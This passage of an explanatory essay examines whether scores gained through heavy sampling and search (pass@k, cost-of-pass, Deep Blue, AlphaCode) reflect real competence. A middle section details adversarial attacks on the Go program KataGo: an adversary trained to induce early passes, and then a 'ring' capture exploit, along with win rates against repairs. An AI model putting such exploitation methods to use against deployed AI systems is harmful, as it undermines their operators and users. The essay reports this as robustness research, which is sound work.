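# When a Score Gained by Massive Sampling and Search Counts as Real Competence

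## How extra computation raises a score, and the question it poses

An AI system often scores higher on a test when it may use more computation for each task, even if the underlying model stays the same. Developers use computation once, in training, to set the model's internal parameters. Running the trained model on a task takes further computation, which researchers call test-time compute. The most a system may use on one task is its budget, which evaluators measure in dollars, hours, attempts or tokens (units of text, each roughly a short word or part of one).

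Take two systems that repair faulty programs. One produces a working repair on nine tries in ten. The other manages it once in a thousand tries, but its operators let it try a few thousand times, run every attempt through a set of tests and hand in one that passes. Each system gets the point. The nine-in-ten system is plainly competent at repairing programs. It is much less clear what to call the one-in-a-thousand system, since the tests and the sheer number of tries did a good deal of the work. (Philosophers have an older version of this puzzle, about what separates an ability from a lucky success.)

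Researchers disagree about how to read such scores. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argued in a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, that a single benchmark number hides what models can do, because performance increasingly depends on test-time compute. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) were more skeptical of scores raised by extra tries, and counted retrying among the "scientifically meaningless methods" of raising accuracy. They compared elaborate AI agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, with a simple baseline that reran one model up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, until the code passed some example tests. The baseline did about as well as the best agent, and one of the agents cost over 50 times as much to run as the baseline.

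### Ways to spend more on a task

The most direct way to raise a score with extra computation is to let a model write more before it answers, so that it can work through intermediate steps, notice a mistake and go back. A run can get very long when the model has tools such as a programming environment. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) allowed single runs of 5 to 30 million tokens on five benchmarks. None of the models could take in that much text at once, so whenever the running record passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary the model had written.

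A second way to use extra computation is to run the model on the same question many times, starting from scratch each time. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens and the software picks among them at random, so two runs on the same question diverge. Each run is called a sample. A setting called temperature controls how random the picking is, and the best setting depends on how many samples one draws. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that, for a fairly small code-writing model, a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 was best for a hundred, because more varied samples help when only one has to be correct.

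Tree search combines sequential and parallel methods, so *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) classifies it as a hybrid method. The program generates several possible next steps, a separate scoring model rates each partial solution, and the program extends the promising ones and drops the rest. The usual scoring model is a "process reward model", which *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes as judging whether the current step is logically valid. Search in general means generating and comparing many candidates, and people call it brute force when little knowledge guides which candidates the program tries.

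Finally, the system can submit an answer, get a reply and try again. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run under two conditions. In one, the model learned whether each answer was correct (oracle feedback). In the other, it saw only "Your answer has been saved". On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions across many disciplines, resubmission added 25.2 percentage points with oracle feedback and 9.3 without. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the gains were 7.5 and 5.3 points, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. A good part of what looks like persistence on Humanity's Last Exam therefore comes from telling the model that its answers are wrong.

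### Generating an answer and recognising it

All of these methods must produce a correct answer somewhere among the attempts and identify which attempt it is. *Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) calls the first task coverage and the second precision. A verifier is whatever identifies the correct attempt. It may be a proof checker that accepts or rejects a formal proof line by line, a set of software tests, a second model that scores answers, or a person.

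Best-of-n is the simplest way to combine sampling and selection. The system draws n samples, ranks them by some selection rule, and submits only the top one. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the mathematician Emily Riehl compared this to several students working on a problem separately, then meeting to pick the best solution and submitting only that one. Human contestants would also score better if the rules let them do this.

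An early result shows how much the selection rule matters. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, an OpenAI model for writing code, on HumanEval. With one sample per problem, it solved 37.7%. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when they used each problem's own tests to choose a sample, but 44.5% when they chose the sample to which the model had assigned the highest average probability. Both 100-sample results used the same model, so the 33-point difference came from using the tests to choose.

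Test protocols can hide this. In the condition without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues still credited a run on the right-or-wrong benchmarks if any of its submissions was correct, so the grader picked out the correct answer and the model did not have to. When they counted only the first or the last submission, which they thought closer to real use, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, models would reach a good answer and then abandon it.

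### What pass@k measures

Write p for the probability that one attempt at a given task succeeds. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten tries, 63% in 100 and 99% in 459. The one-in-a-thousand system from the opening example needs 1,000 tries to reach 63%, and about 2,300 to reach the 90% that its rival has on a single try.

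Pass@k is the average of this quantity over all the tasks in a benchmark, which gives the share of tasks for which at least one of k samples is correct. Brown and colleagues call it "coverage". Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. The formula has to be applied to each task before averaging. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two models with the same pass@1 of 0.5. One has an even chance of solving each problem, while the other always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Pass@10 is 99.9% for the first model and 50% for the second, which stays at 50% however many tries it gets.

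Nobody knows p in advance, so evaluators have to estimate it, and drawing k samples once to see whether any is right gives a very noisy answer. Chen and colleagues instead drew n = 200 samples for each problem, counted the number c that were correct, and worked out how often a random selection of k from those 200 would include at least one correct sample:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the share of possible selections that contain only failures. With 2 correct samples out of 200 and k = 100, the fraction is (100 × 99) / (200 × 199), or about 0.25, so the estimate is about 75%.

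Putting the observed rate, 2 in 200, straight into the simpler formula gives 63%, but Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. Pass@k flattens out as p grows, so overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it, and the shortcut comes out too low on average. The version with counts is right on average, although any one batch of samples can still be lucky. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a later paper that shares its main title with the one by Dragoi and colleagues, states that the samples must be independent draws from the model and that n should be reasonably large compared with k.

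Large values of k also blur differences that a user would care about. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which a single Codex sample succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. At k = 100, the formula gives a probability of nearly 1 for the first two and 0.39 for the third, so the score no longer distinguishes a problem the model solves nine times in ten from one it fails five times in six.

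### What one success costs

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines the expected spending per correct answer, or cost-of-pass, as the cost of one attempt divided by p. It is infinite when p is zero. At ten cents an attempt, a success costs about 11 cents for the system that succeeds nine times in ten and $100 for the one that succeeds once in a thousand. Even $100 is worth paying if a working repair is worth $1,000 to somebody.

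That calculation assumes a verifier that is free and never wrong. Erol and colleagues acknowledge that their main results leave out the cost of checking, though their framework can include it. Suppose that an engineer has to check every attempt, at $5 each. The nine-in-ten system would then cost $5.67 per success and the one-in-a-thousand system $5,100. Errors in checking do even more damage. A verifier that wrongly passes one bad answer in a hundred would let through about ten false repairs for every real one from the one-in-a-thousand system.

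Erol and colleagues showed that random guessing can defeat their own measure, cost-of-pass, which is the expected cost of getting a correct answer. They had a small, cheap model answer multiple-choice questions at random. With four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, so a correct answer costs four guesses on average. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the guesser's cost-of-pass was about $0.0002. The best real model's was $8.07, even with a human expert filling in wherever that was cheaper. But the guesser is useless to anyone who doesn't already have the answer key.

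Cost-of-pass also ignores any consequences of a failure beyond the price of the attempt, and because it averages over many attempts, it doesn't help a user who gets only one. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, points out in a 2026 review of such metrics that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%.

### From a rising curve to a claim about capability

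Because a system's score depends on its budget, several groups now want evaluators to report how the score changes with the budget. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls a plot of this relationship a capability curve. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that if the curve is still rising when the test stops, the reported score is a lower bound on what the model can do. A plateau is the part of the curve where more budget no longer helps noticeably. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, define this as a gain of less than one percentage point for a tenfold increase in tokens.

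The measured gain from extra tokens differs a great deal from one benchmark to another. On FrontierMath, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average, with wide variation between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of real software repairs, nearly doubling an already large budget of 16 million tokens added 0.3 points.

Evaluators usually plot these curves with computation on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step to the right multiplies the amount used. *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, warns that a straight line on such a chart looks like steady progress even though the computation needed for each further point rises exponentially. The essay calls this the characteristic signature of brute force, but allows that refined methods sometimes need exponentially more computation too. The pass@k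 formula shows how repetition alone can produce the pattern. For any one task with a small p, the chance of a success climbs from 10% to 90% as the number of tries grows about 22-fold. On a benchmark whose tasks range from fairly easy to nearly hopeless, these climbs start at different points and together can look like a smooth, lasting rise. A rising line could therefore come from a model that works through harder problems by thinking longer, or from one that just makes more attempts.

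Even so, the rise supports an argument that many people find natural:

1. The system's score on some kind of task rises when its budget rises.
2. The score is still rising at the largest budgets that anyone has tried.
3. The price of computation keeps falling.
4. Therefore the system already has the capability, and only cost stands in the way of using it.

The third step has decent support. Forethought's essay combined an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed about threefold a year with hardware that gets about 1.4 times cheaper a year, for a total fall in cost of about fourfold a year. At that pace, a thousand tries will cost in five years what one try costs now. Forethought cautions that the algorithmic estimate comes from training and may not apply to test-time compute. Erol and colleagues measured the cost of correct answers directly. Their fitted trend shows the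 lowest available cost halving every 2.6 months on one set of competition mathematics problems, and every 7.1 months on a harder set, between May 2024 and February 2025. AISI partly supports the fourth step by saying that prohibitively expensive capabilities may become cheaper and more accessible over time, but it doesn't say that every high-budget success is such a capability.

The argument can fail in at least four places, one of which is chance. Brown and colleagues note that any model that gives every possible text a non-zero probability will eventually solve every problem, given unlimited samples. This happens soon when there are few possible answers. Dragoi and colleagues found that, on a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers among them, a model with no special training for those problems got every one right at least once in 8,192 tries. To guard against this, *Transformation-Augmented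 GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32, because larger values give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if at least two separate runs solve it (they made five per feedback condition). That rules out a single lucky run, but not lucky guesses within a run, where the model may submit hundreds of answers and be told each time whether it was right.

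The second is the lack of a verifier. Tests can check a program and a proof checker can check a formal proof, but legal opinions and business plans have no comparable check. A correct answer among a thousand samples is of little use if nobody can identify it. Brown and colleagues found that common selection methods stopped improving after a few hundred samples, while coverage kept rising.

The curve may also flatten early, in which case the second step would fail. On HealthBench, all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and a cap of 10 million made almost no difference. They add that a flat curve can come from the test's set-up, such as the tools available or how the budget is split between long and short runs, so a plateau doesn't prove a limit in the model either.

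Last, success on the test may not transfer to new tasks. Kapoor and colleagues found that many agent benchmarks hold out too few unseen tasks, or none, so developers can end up, sometimes unintentionally, with agents that rely on shortcuts specific to the benchmark. Repeated sampling has a simpler version of this problem. A thousand tries at one faulty program may yield one repair, but they leave the model unchanged, so the next faulty program will need another thousand tries and its own tests.

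## Board games won by search

Long before language models, people argued about whether a machine that wins at chess by searching is really any good. A chess program uses its extra computation to compare possible moves within each turn, but it then has to commit to one and can't replay the game until it wins.

### How a chess program searches

A chess program builds a game tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each reply branches again. A ply is one move by one side. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) gives the average number of legal moves as about 35, so a tree four plies deep ends in about 1.5 million positions and a tree six plies deep in 1.8 billion. Except near the end of a game, no program can follow every line to checkmate or a draw, so the program stops at some depth and scores the positions there with an evaluation function,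 a formula that counts the pieces and adjusts for things like the safety of the king.

The program then works backwards from those scores using a procedure called minimax. On its own turns, it takes the branch with the highest score, and on the opponent's turns, it assumes the opponent will take the branch with the lowest.

Much of the tree can be skipped without any risk. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level. It turns to a second move and sees that one of the replies wins its queen. The other 34 replies no longer matter, because the second move is already worse than the first. This is alpha-beta pruning, and it gives the same answer as a full search. With W moves in each position and a depth of D plies, a program that happens to try the best move first everywhere has to score only

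W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

end positions, where the brackets mean rounding D/2 up and down. For six plies of chess that is 85,749 positions instead of 1.8 billion. Real programs don't know the best move in advance, but they get part of the saving by trying likely moves first, such as captures.

### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5–2.5 in a six-game match. An earlier version had lost to him 4–2 in February 1996. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe the machine they built. It had 480 special-purpose chess chips, each able to search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, attached to a computer with 30 ordinary processors. The processors searched the upper part of the tree and passed the last few plies to the chips. In the 1997 match the system averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches. The chips could in principle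 have searched about a billion, but splitting one search among hundreds of processors wastes a lot of work.

In three minutes, Deep Blue examined every line to a depth of about 12 plies and followed some lines much further. When a move left only one good reply, the program gave the line credit. Once a line had enough credit, the program searched it more deeply than the rest, which the designers called a search extension. They estimated that in one position from the match, a smaller version of the machine followed some lines for up to 40 plies. They wanted a selective search because strong human players calculate further ahead than any uniform search could reach. Their earlier machine, Deep Thought, had lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, who had plainly looked further ahead than it did.

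Deep Blue's evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features. Some were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square, while others described how freely a rook could advance along its file. Before each search, the program adjusted the features' weights to suit the position. The team had added many features after seeing what went wrong in the 1996 games and in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

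### What another ply is worth

In 1982, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the chess machine Belle, measured how much strength a deeper search adds by playing Belle against copies of itself that searched one ply less. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reviews his result and those that followed. Belle gained an average of 246 rating points per ply between depths of 3 and 8. (A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%, with a draw counting as half a win.) Similar experiments between 1983 and 1997 found gains of 195 to 232 points per ply, with no clear sign that the gains were shrinking.

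Heinz showed that none of these experiments could have settled the matter. Their fixed-depth matches lasted 16 to 80 games, and he calculated that at least 1,000 were needed. He then ran 14,650 games between versions of Fritz 6, a commercial program, on ordinary PCs. Searching 7 plies instead of 6 added 169 points, while searching 12 instead of 11 added 84. As depth increased, the deeper version still lost about 11% of its games, but its wins fell from 56% to 36% and draws replaced them. Some of the decline in gains may therefore occur because strong chess players often draw against each other. His experiment also covered only one program.

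Each extra ply multiplies the work several times, so these programs needed exponentially more computation for a gain that eventually shrank. Forethought's essay called this pattern the signature of brute force. Even so, each extra ply made the program measurably better at beating a competent opponent.

### McCarthy's criticism and the reply

The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the Drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use for experiments. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, took up the comparison in *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review published in *Science* a month after Kasparov's defeat. He wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding flies for racing, in which case "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." He had already complained in draft notes from 1989, *Some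 Drosophilae of Artificial Intelligence*, that chess programming had become more like a sport and a business than a science.

He thought the amount of computation measured how little researchers understood. Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player to reach its level of play, and he named three human methods that programs of the day did not use. People discard most moves without examining them, and they reject a move because a similar one failed in a similar position. Some early programs had used these two methods, but programmers abandoned them and relied on computing power instead. People also divide the board into regions, analyse each one separately and then consider how the regions interact, whereas chess programs evaluated only the whole position.

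In their half of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Herbert Simon and Toshinori Munakata responded to IBM's publicity, which had stressed processing power. They estimated that Deep Blue had roughly doubled its speed since 1996. After pruning, each extra ply multiplied its work by four or five, so doubling the speed added at most half a ply to its search. Yet Kasparov and the grandmasters who watched noticed a change in the quality of its play, especially in how it adapted to different kinds of position. Simon and Munakata concluded that most of the improvement came from added chess knowledge.

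The designers' later paper supports them. Campbell and colleagues report that they considered the search good enough after 1996 and spent the vast majority of their time on the evaluation function. The ratings also roughly fit. Half a ply would be worth about 100 rating points on the early self-play figures, or about 40 on Heinz's figure for 12 plies, while the change in match score from 2 out of 6 to 3.5 out of 6 corresponds to about 180. But two six-game matches are far too few to measure the change reliably, and the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, in the other half of the same article, thought that Kasparov had prepared badly.

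Knowledge may explain the improvement between the two matches without explaining the level of play, since both versions searched tens of millions of positions a second. At the 1980 world computer championship, Belle, which relied on special hardware for speed, convincingly won a playoff against Chaos, one of the last programs to discard most moves early. Marsland took this as perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge.

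McCarthy's arithmetic is sound. Simon and Munakata estimated that a grandmaster almost never examines more than 1,000 branches when choosing a move. At its average speed, Deep Blue could examine about 23 billion positions in three minutes, or 23 million times as many. His complaint about selectivity is weaker, because Deep Blue's search extensions concentrated effort on forcing lines, much as a strong player does. He added in a footnote that he had since heard that Deep Blue also discarded some moves deep in the tree. The published design has no equivalent of dividing the board into regions or rejecting a move by analogy.

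*Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, Ensmenger's 2011 history of the field, also supports McCarthy's view of the scientific yield. It concludes that computer chess produced little fundamental theory and distracted researchers from more general methods. Marsland did draw a lesson from the same record, though not the kind McCarthy had hoped for. He argued that because almost every method AI experts had proposed for chess had failed, researchers had to accept brute force as an essential part of intelligent systems.

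Deep Blue played very strong chess, and its strength was still real even though its method was mostly not a human one. The one-in-a-thousand repair program from the previous section depends on outside tests to find its single good attempt. Deep Blue had no such help and had to choose among its billions of lines with its own evaluation function, against an opponent who was trying to punish every mistake.

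### Stronger play with less search

McCarthy also predicted that computers could play champion-level chess with far less computation, and he wanted tournaments to limit it severely. His prediction proved right in 2006, when Deep Fritz, running on a personal computer, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 while examining about 8 million positions a second, a sixteenth of Deep Blue's average.

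DeepMind's AlphaZero replaced the handwritten evaluation function with a neural network that learned by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. The network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and the search mostly follows its suggestions. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in 2018 that AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second in chess, against about 60 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match between them. However, running a large network on one position takes far more arithmetic than a conventional evaluation did, and AlphaZero used specialised chips to do it, so its total computation was not a thousand times smaller.

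Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, removed the search during play. They trained a network with 270 million parameters on 10 million games in which Stockfish had scored the available moves. The network scores each legal move once and plays the best, without working out any replies. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

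The same thing happened in Go, which McCarthy had expected to stay hard for computers until they could divide the board into regions. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, is built along the same lines as AlphaZero. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that its network alone, with no search, played about as well as a top-100 European player. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the threshold for superhuman play by a later version at 64 visits per move. (A visit is one step of the search, which usually adds one position to the tree.)

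The heavy search used in 1997 reflected a crude evaluation function, not fake skill. A better evaluation can replace much of the search during play, but here much of that evaluation was learned from earlier search, so much of the computation moved from playing to training. Ruoss and colleagues trained on moves that Stockfish had scored by searching, and KataGo's network learns to imitate the results of its own searches.

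### An attack on KataGo

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. Wang and colleagues looked for positions that the Go program KataGo misjudges. They trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its internals, and training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

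An early version of the adversary won by getting KataGo, a Go program, to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass and trained a new adversary, which lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Human amateurs easily beat this adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals.

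The ring attack won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search. It won 97% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already well beyond the best humans. It won 82% at one million visits and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but the overall decline is clear. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

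In ordinary play, that much extra search would make the program much stronger. Going from 4,096 visits to ten million takes about eleven doublings, and each doubling of speed adds about 150 to 250 rating points, according to an estimate on KataGo's training site. The gains surely shrink at such depths, as they did in chess. But even if each doubling added only about 50 points, the deeper-searching copy would take about 96% of the points against the copy using 4,096 visits. Yet the deeper-searching copy still lost most of its games against the ring attack.

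A likely reason is that the search depends on the network's evaluations of positions. In the games KataGo lost, its estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. If the network scores nearly every position along a losing line as a win, searching more of those positions mostly repeats the error until the search reaches the capture itself. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits of its own did not help it, which suggests that it wasn't winning by looking further ahead.

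The weakness is simple enough for a person to exploit. One of the paper's authors, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which is enough for a professional to beat practically anyone.

### Attempts at repair

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began to start a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it recovered after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng and colleagues then attacked later KataGo networks and tried two repairs. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's usual type of network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a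 transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives the results, including one from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The rows involve several adversaries, so they do not form a single curve.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022, before any repair | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
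| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | *Adversarial policies in Go* |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds, against the last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
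| After nine rounds, against a newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds, against a newly trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Transformer version | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The repairs made KataGo harder to attack, and sometimes extra search then stopped an attack almost completely, as in the drop from 81% to 4%. The repairs also worked well against any attack that KataGo had already met in training. But KataGo did not learn the general idea, so a new adversary could win with a ring of a slightly different shape. A human beginner who has had the trick explained can defend against all the variants. The transformer had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method. A program that only plays copies of itself may rarely meet such positions.

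The newest network the researchers attacked dates from May 2024, and KataGo's site has released stronger ones since, most recently in April 2026. In August 2026, the Chinese news report 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) covered a livestream by Ke Jie, a top player who lost 0–3 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017. He said that people can now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing moves that look senseless, even after giving the program nine stones. His remark is not a measured win rate, but it matches what the researchers' own expert had done.

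KataGo is much harder to beat in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. But according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. In the second game he protected his lead with careful, solid play, yet still thought at one point that he was losing. KataGo is strong in the positions that come up when both sides are trying to play good Go, but that strength is little evidence of how well it will play when its opponent is steering towards a ring.

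## Programming contests entered with a million samples

A chess or Go program has to commit to each move, but an entrant in a programming contest can submit a few wrong programs before a right one. In 2022 DeepMind took advantage of this with AlphaCode, which wrote up to a million programs for each problem, nearly all of them wrong, and submitted at most ten.

A typical contest sets five to ten problems and lasts about three hours. Each problem has a long description, a limit on running time and one or more example tests, which are inputs with their correct outputs. Contestants write a program, try it on the examples and send it to a server, which runs it on a much larger set of hidden tests and reports whether it passed. Wrong submissions carry a penalty.

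### How AlphaCode worked

Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, describe the system. Its largest model had 41 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained it first on public code and then on past contest problems with people's solutions. For each new problem, AlphaCode went through four steps:

1. The model wrote up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. To make them differ, each prompt included a randomly chosen topic and difficulty rating.
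2. The system ran every program on the example tests and discarded those that failed. This removed about 99% of them, though tens of thousands could remain. On about one problem in ten, no program passed.
3. A second model invented more test inputs. Nobody had the correct outputs for these, but programs that gave identical outputs on all of them probably did the same thing, so the system put them in one cluster.
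4. The system submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest, up to a total of ten. Li and colleagues suggest that this order worked best because programs can be wrong in many ways, while correct ones tend to behave alike.

DeepMind tested AlphaCode on ten contests that the website Codeforces held in December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. DeepMind limited AlphaCode to ten submissions per problem, which the contest rules did not require. With this limit, on average 54.3% of the participants did better than AlphaCode, which used 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved. Without the limit, 48.8% did better, but AlphaCode used 28.8 submissions per solved problem.

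The researchers also measured how the solve rate depended on the number of programs, using a set of problems that the model had not seen in training. These are the results for the 41-billion-parameter model, always with at most ten submissions:

| Programs per problem | Solved without clustering | Solved with clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 28.2% | 31.8% |
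| 1,000,000 | 31.8% | 34.2% |

A better way of choosing could replace a lot of sampling, since 100,000 programs with clustering did as well as a million without it.

Researchers call this growth log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in samples adds roughly the same number of percentage points. With clustering, the successive gains here were 5.2, 5.6 and 2.4 points. At those rates, solving half the problems would have taken between several hundred million and several trillion programs per problem. Li and colleagues wrote that "the costs quickly become prohibitive". But they noticed that the curve was steeper for larger models, and concluded that a better model could reach the same solve rate with exponentially fewer samples.

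AlphaCode got only a little help that human contestants did not. Where a problem allowed several correct outputs, Li and colleagues changed the outputs in the example tests to the most standard ones, which they say gave the system a slight advantage. It chose its ten programs using only the problem statement and the example tests, and they found no sign that it was copying solutions from its training data. So the ranking fairly describes the whole system, which did slightly worse than the median entrant. The model alone was far weaker. Google DeepMind (2022) presented the sampling and filtering as a replacement for the trial and error people use to debug a draft. But people need far fewer drafts, and they can still write a program without example tests.

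### AlphaCode 2

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023), published less than two years later, describes a system that kept the four steps but replaced the models. DeepMind took Gemini Pro, a much more capable general model, and trained it further on about 15,000 problems with 30 million human solutions. A second copy of Gemini Pro, trained to estimate whether a program was correct, picked the most promising program from each of the ten largest clusters.

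AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 problems from 12 recent contests with a million samples, while the original AlphaCode solved 25%. DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode 2 did better than 85% of participants, compared with 46% for the original. It needed only about 100 samples to match AlphaCode's result with a million.

That is a 10,000-fold reduction in samples. Forethought estimated that cost falls fourfold a year, which would give less than a sixteenfold reduction over the same period. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a sample from Gemini Pro may cost more than one from AlphaCode. But even if each sample cost a hundred times as much, the total cost would still have fallen a hundredfold. DeepMind nevertheless called AlphaCode 2, at its full million samples, "too costly to operate at scale".

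### Small models with thousands of tries

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 independent samples from the same prompt and counted a problem as solved if any sample was correct. On contest problems from AlphaCode's dataset, CodeContests, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one sample and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

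Repeated sampling was sometimes cheaper too. Five tries per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total. One try with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

The 56% figure is weaker evidence of competence than AlphaCode's ranking. AlphaCode had to choose ten programs before getting any results from the hidden tests, whereas Brown and colleagues counted an issue as solved if any of 250 attempts passed the grading tests. Someone with a new bug often has no test yet for a correct fix, and even in this evaluation, the tests for about 11% of the issues gave inconsistent results.

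Results from the Pythia models, an older family released for research, give some idea of how much of the gain was luck. The version with 160 million parameters went from 0.27% to 57% on a set of competition mathematics problems, where only the final answer counts. Yet no Pythia model, even at 12 billion parameters, solved a single CodeContests problem in 10,000 tries. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia was trained on too little code. A weak model can reach a short numerical answer by chance, but hardly ever a whole program that passes hidden tests. Gemma-2B's 7.1% therefore probably reflects some real but very unreliable programming ability.

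Within a family of models, the coverage curves had nearly the same shape but were shifted sideways, so using a stronger model was like multiplying the number of samples by a fixed factor. This may also explain why Li and colleagues saw steeper curves for larger models. If a curve bends upwards at low solve rates, shifting it to the left makes it steeper at any given number of samples.

### Why a benchmark improves more slowly than any of its tasks

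On a single task with success rate p, the chance that k tries all fail, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially as k grows. Whole benchmarks improve much more slowly. Brown and colleagues found that coverage c often roughly follows

c ≈ exp(−a·k^(−b))

where a and b are positive numbers fitted to the data. When coverage is high, the share of tasks still unsolved is then about a·k^(−b), which is a power law. If b is one half, for example, it takes four times as many tries to halve the number of unsolved tasks.

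*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to the mix of tasks in a benchmark. In an invented example, a model solves an easy task once in 10 tries, a medium one once in 100 and a hard one once in 1,000. The table shows the chance that each task is still unsolved after a given number of tries. It also shows results for two invented benchmarks, one with a single task of each kind and the other with 100 easy tasks, 10 medium ones and 1 hard one.

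| Tries | Easy task unsolved | Medium task unsolved | Hard task unsolved | Coverage, one task of each kind | Expected unsolved tasks, 100 easy, 10 medium, 1 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 4% | 101 |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 25% | 45 |
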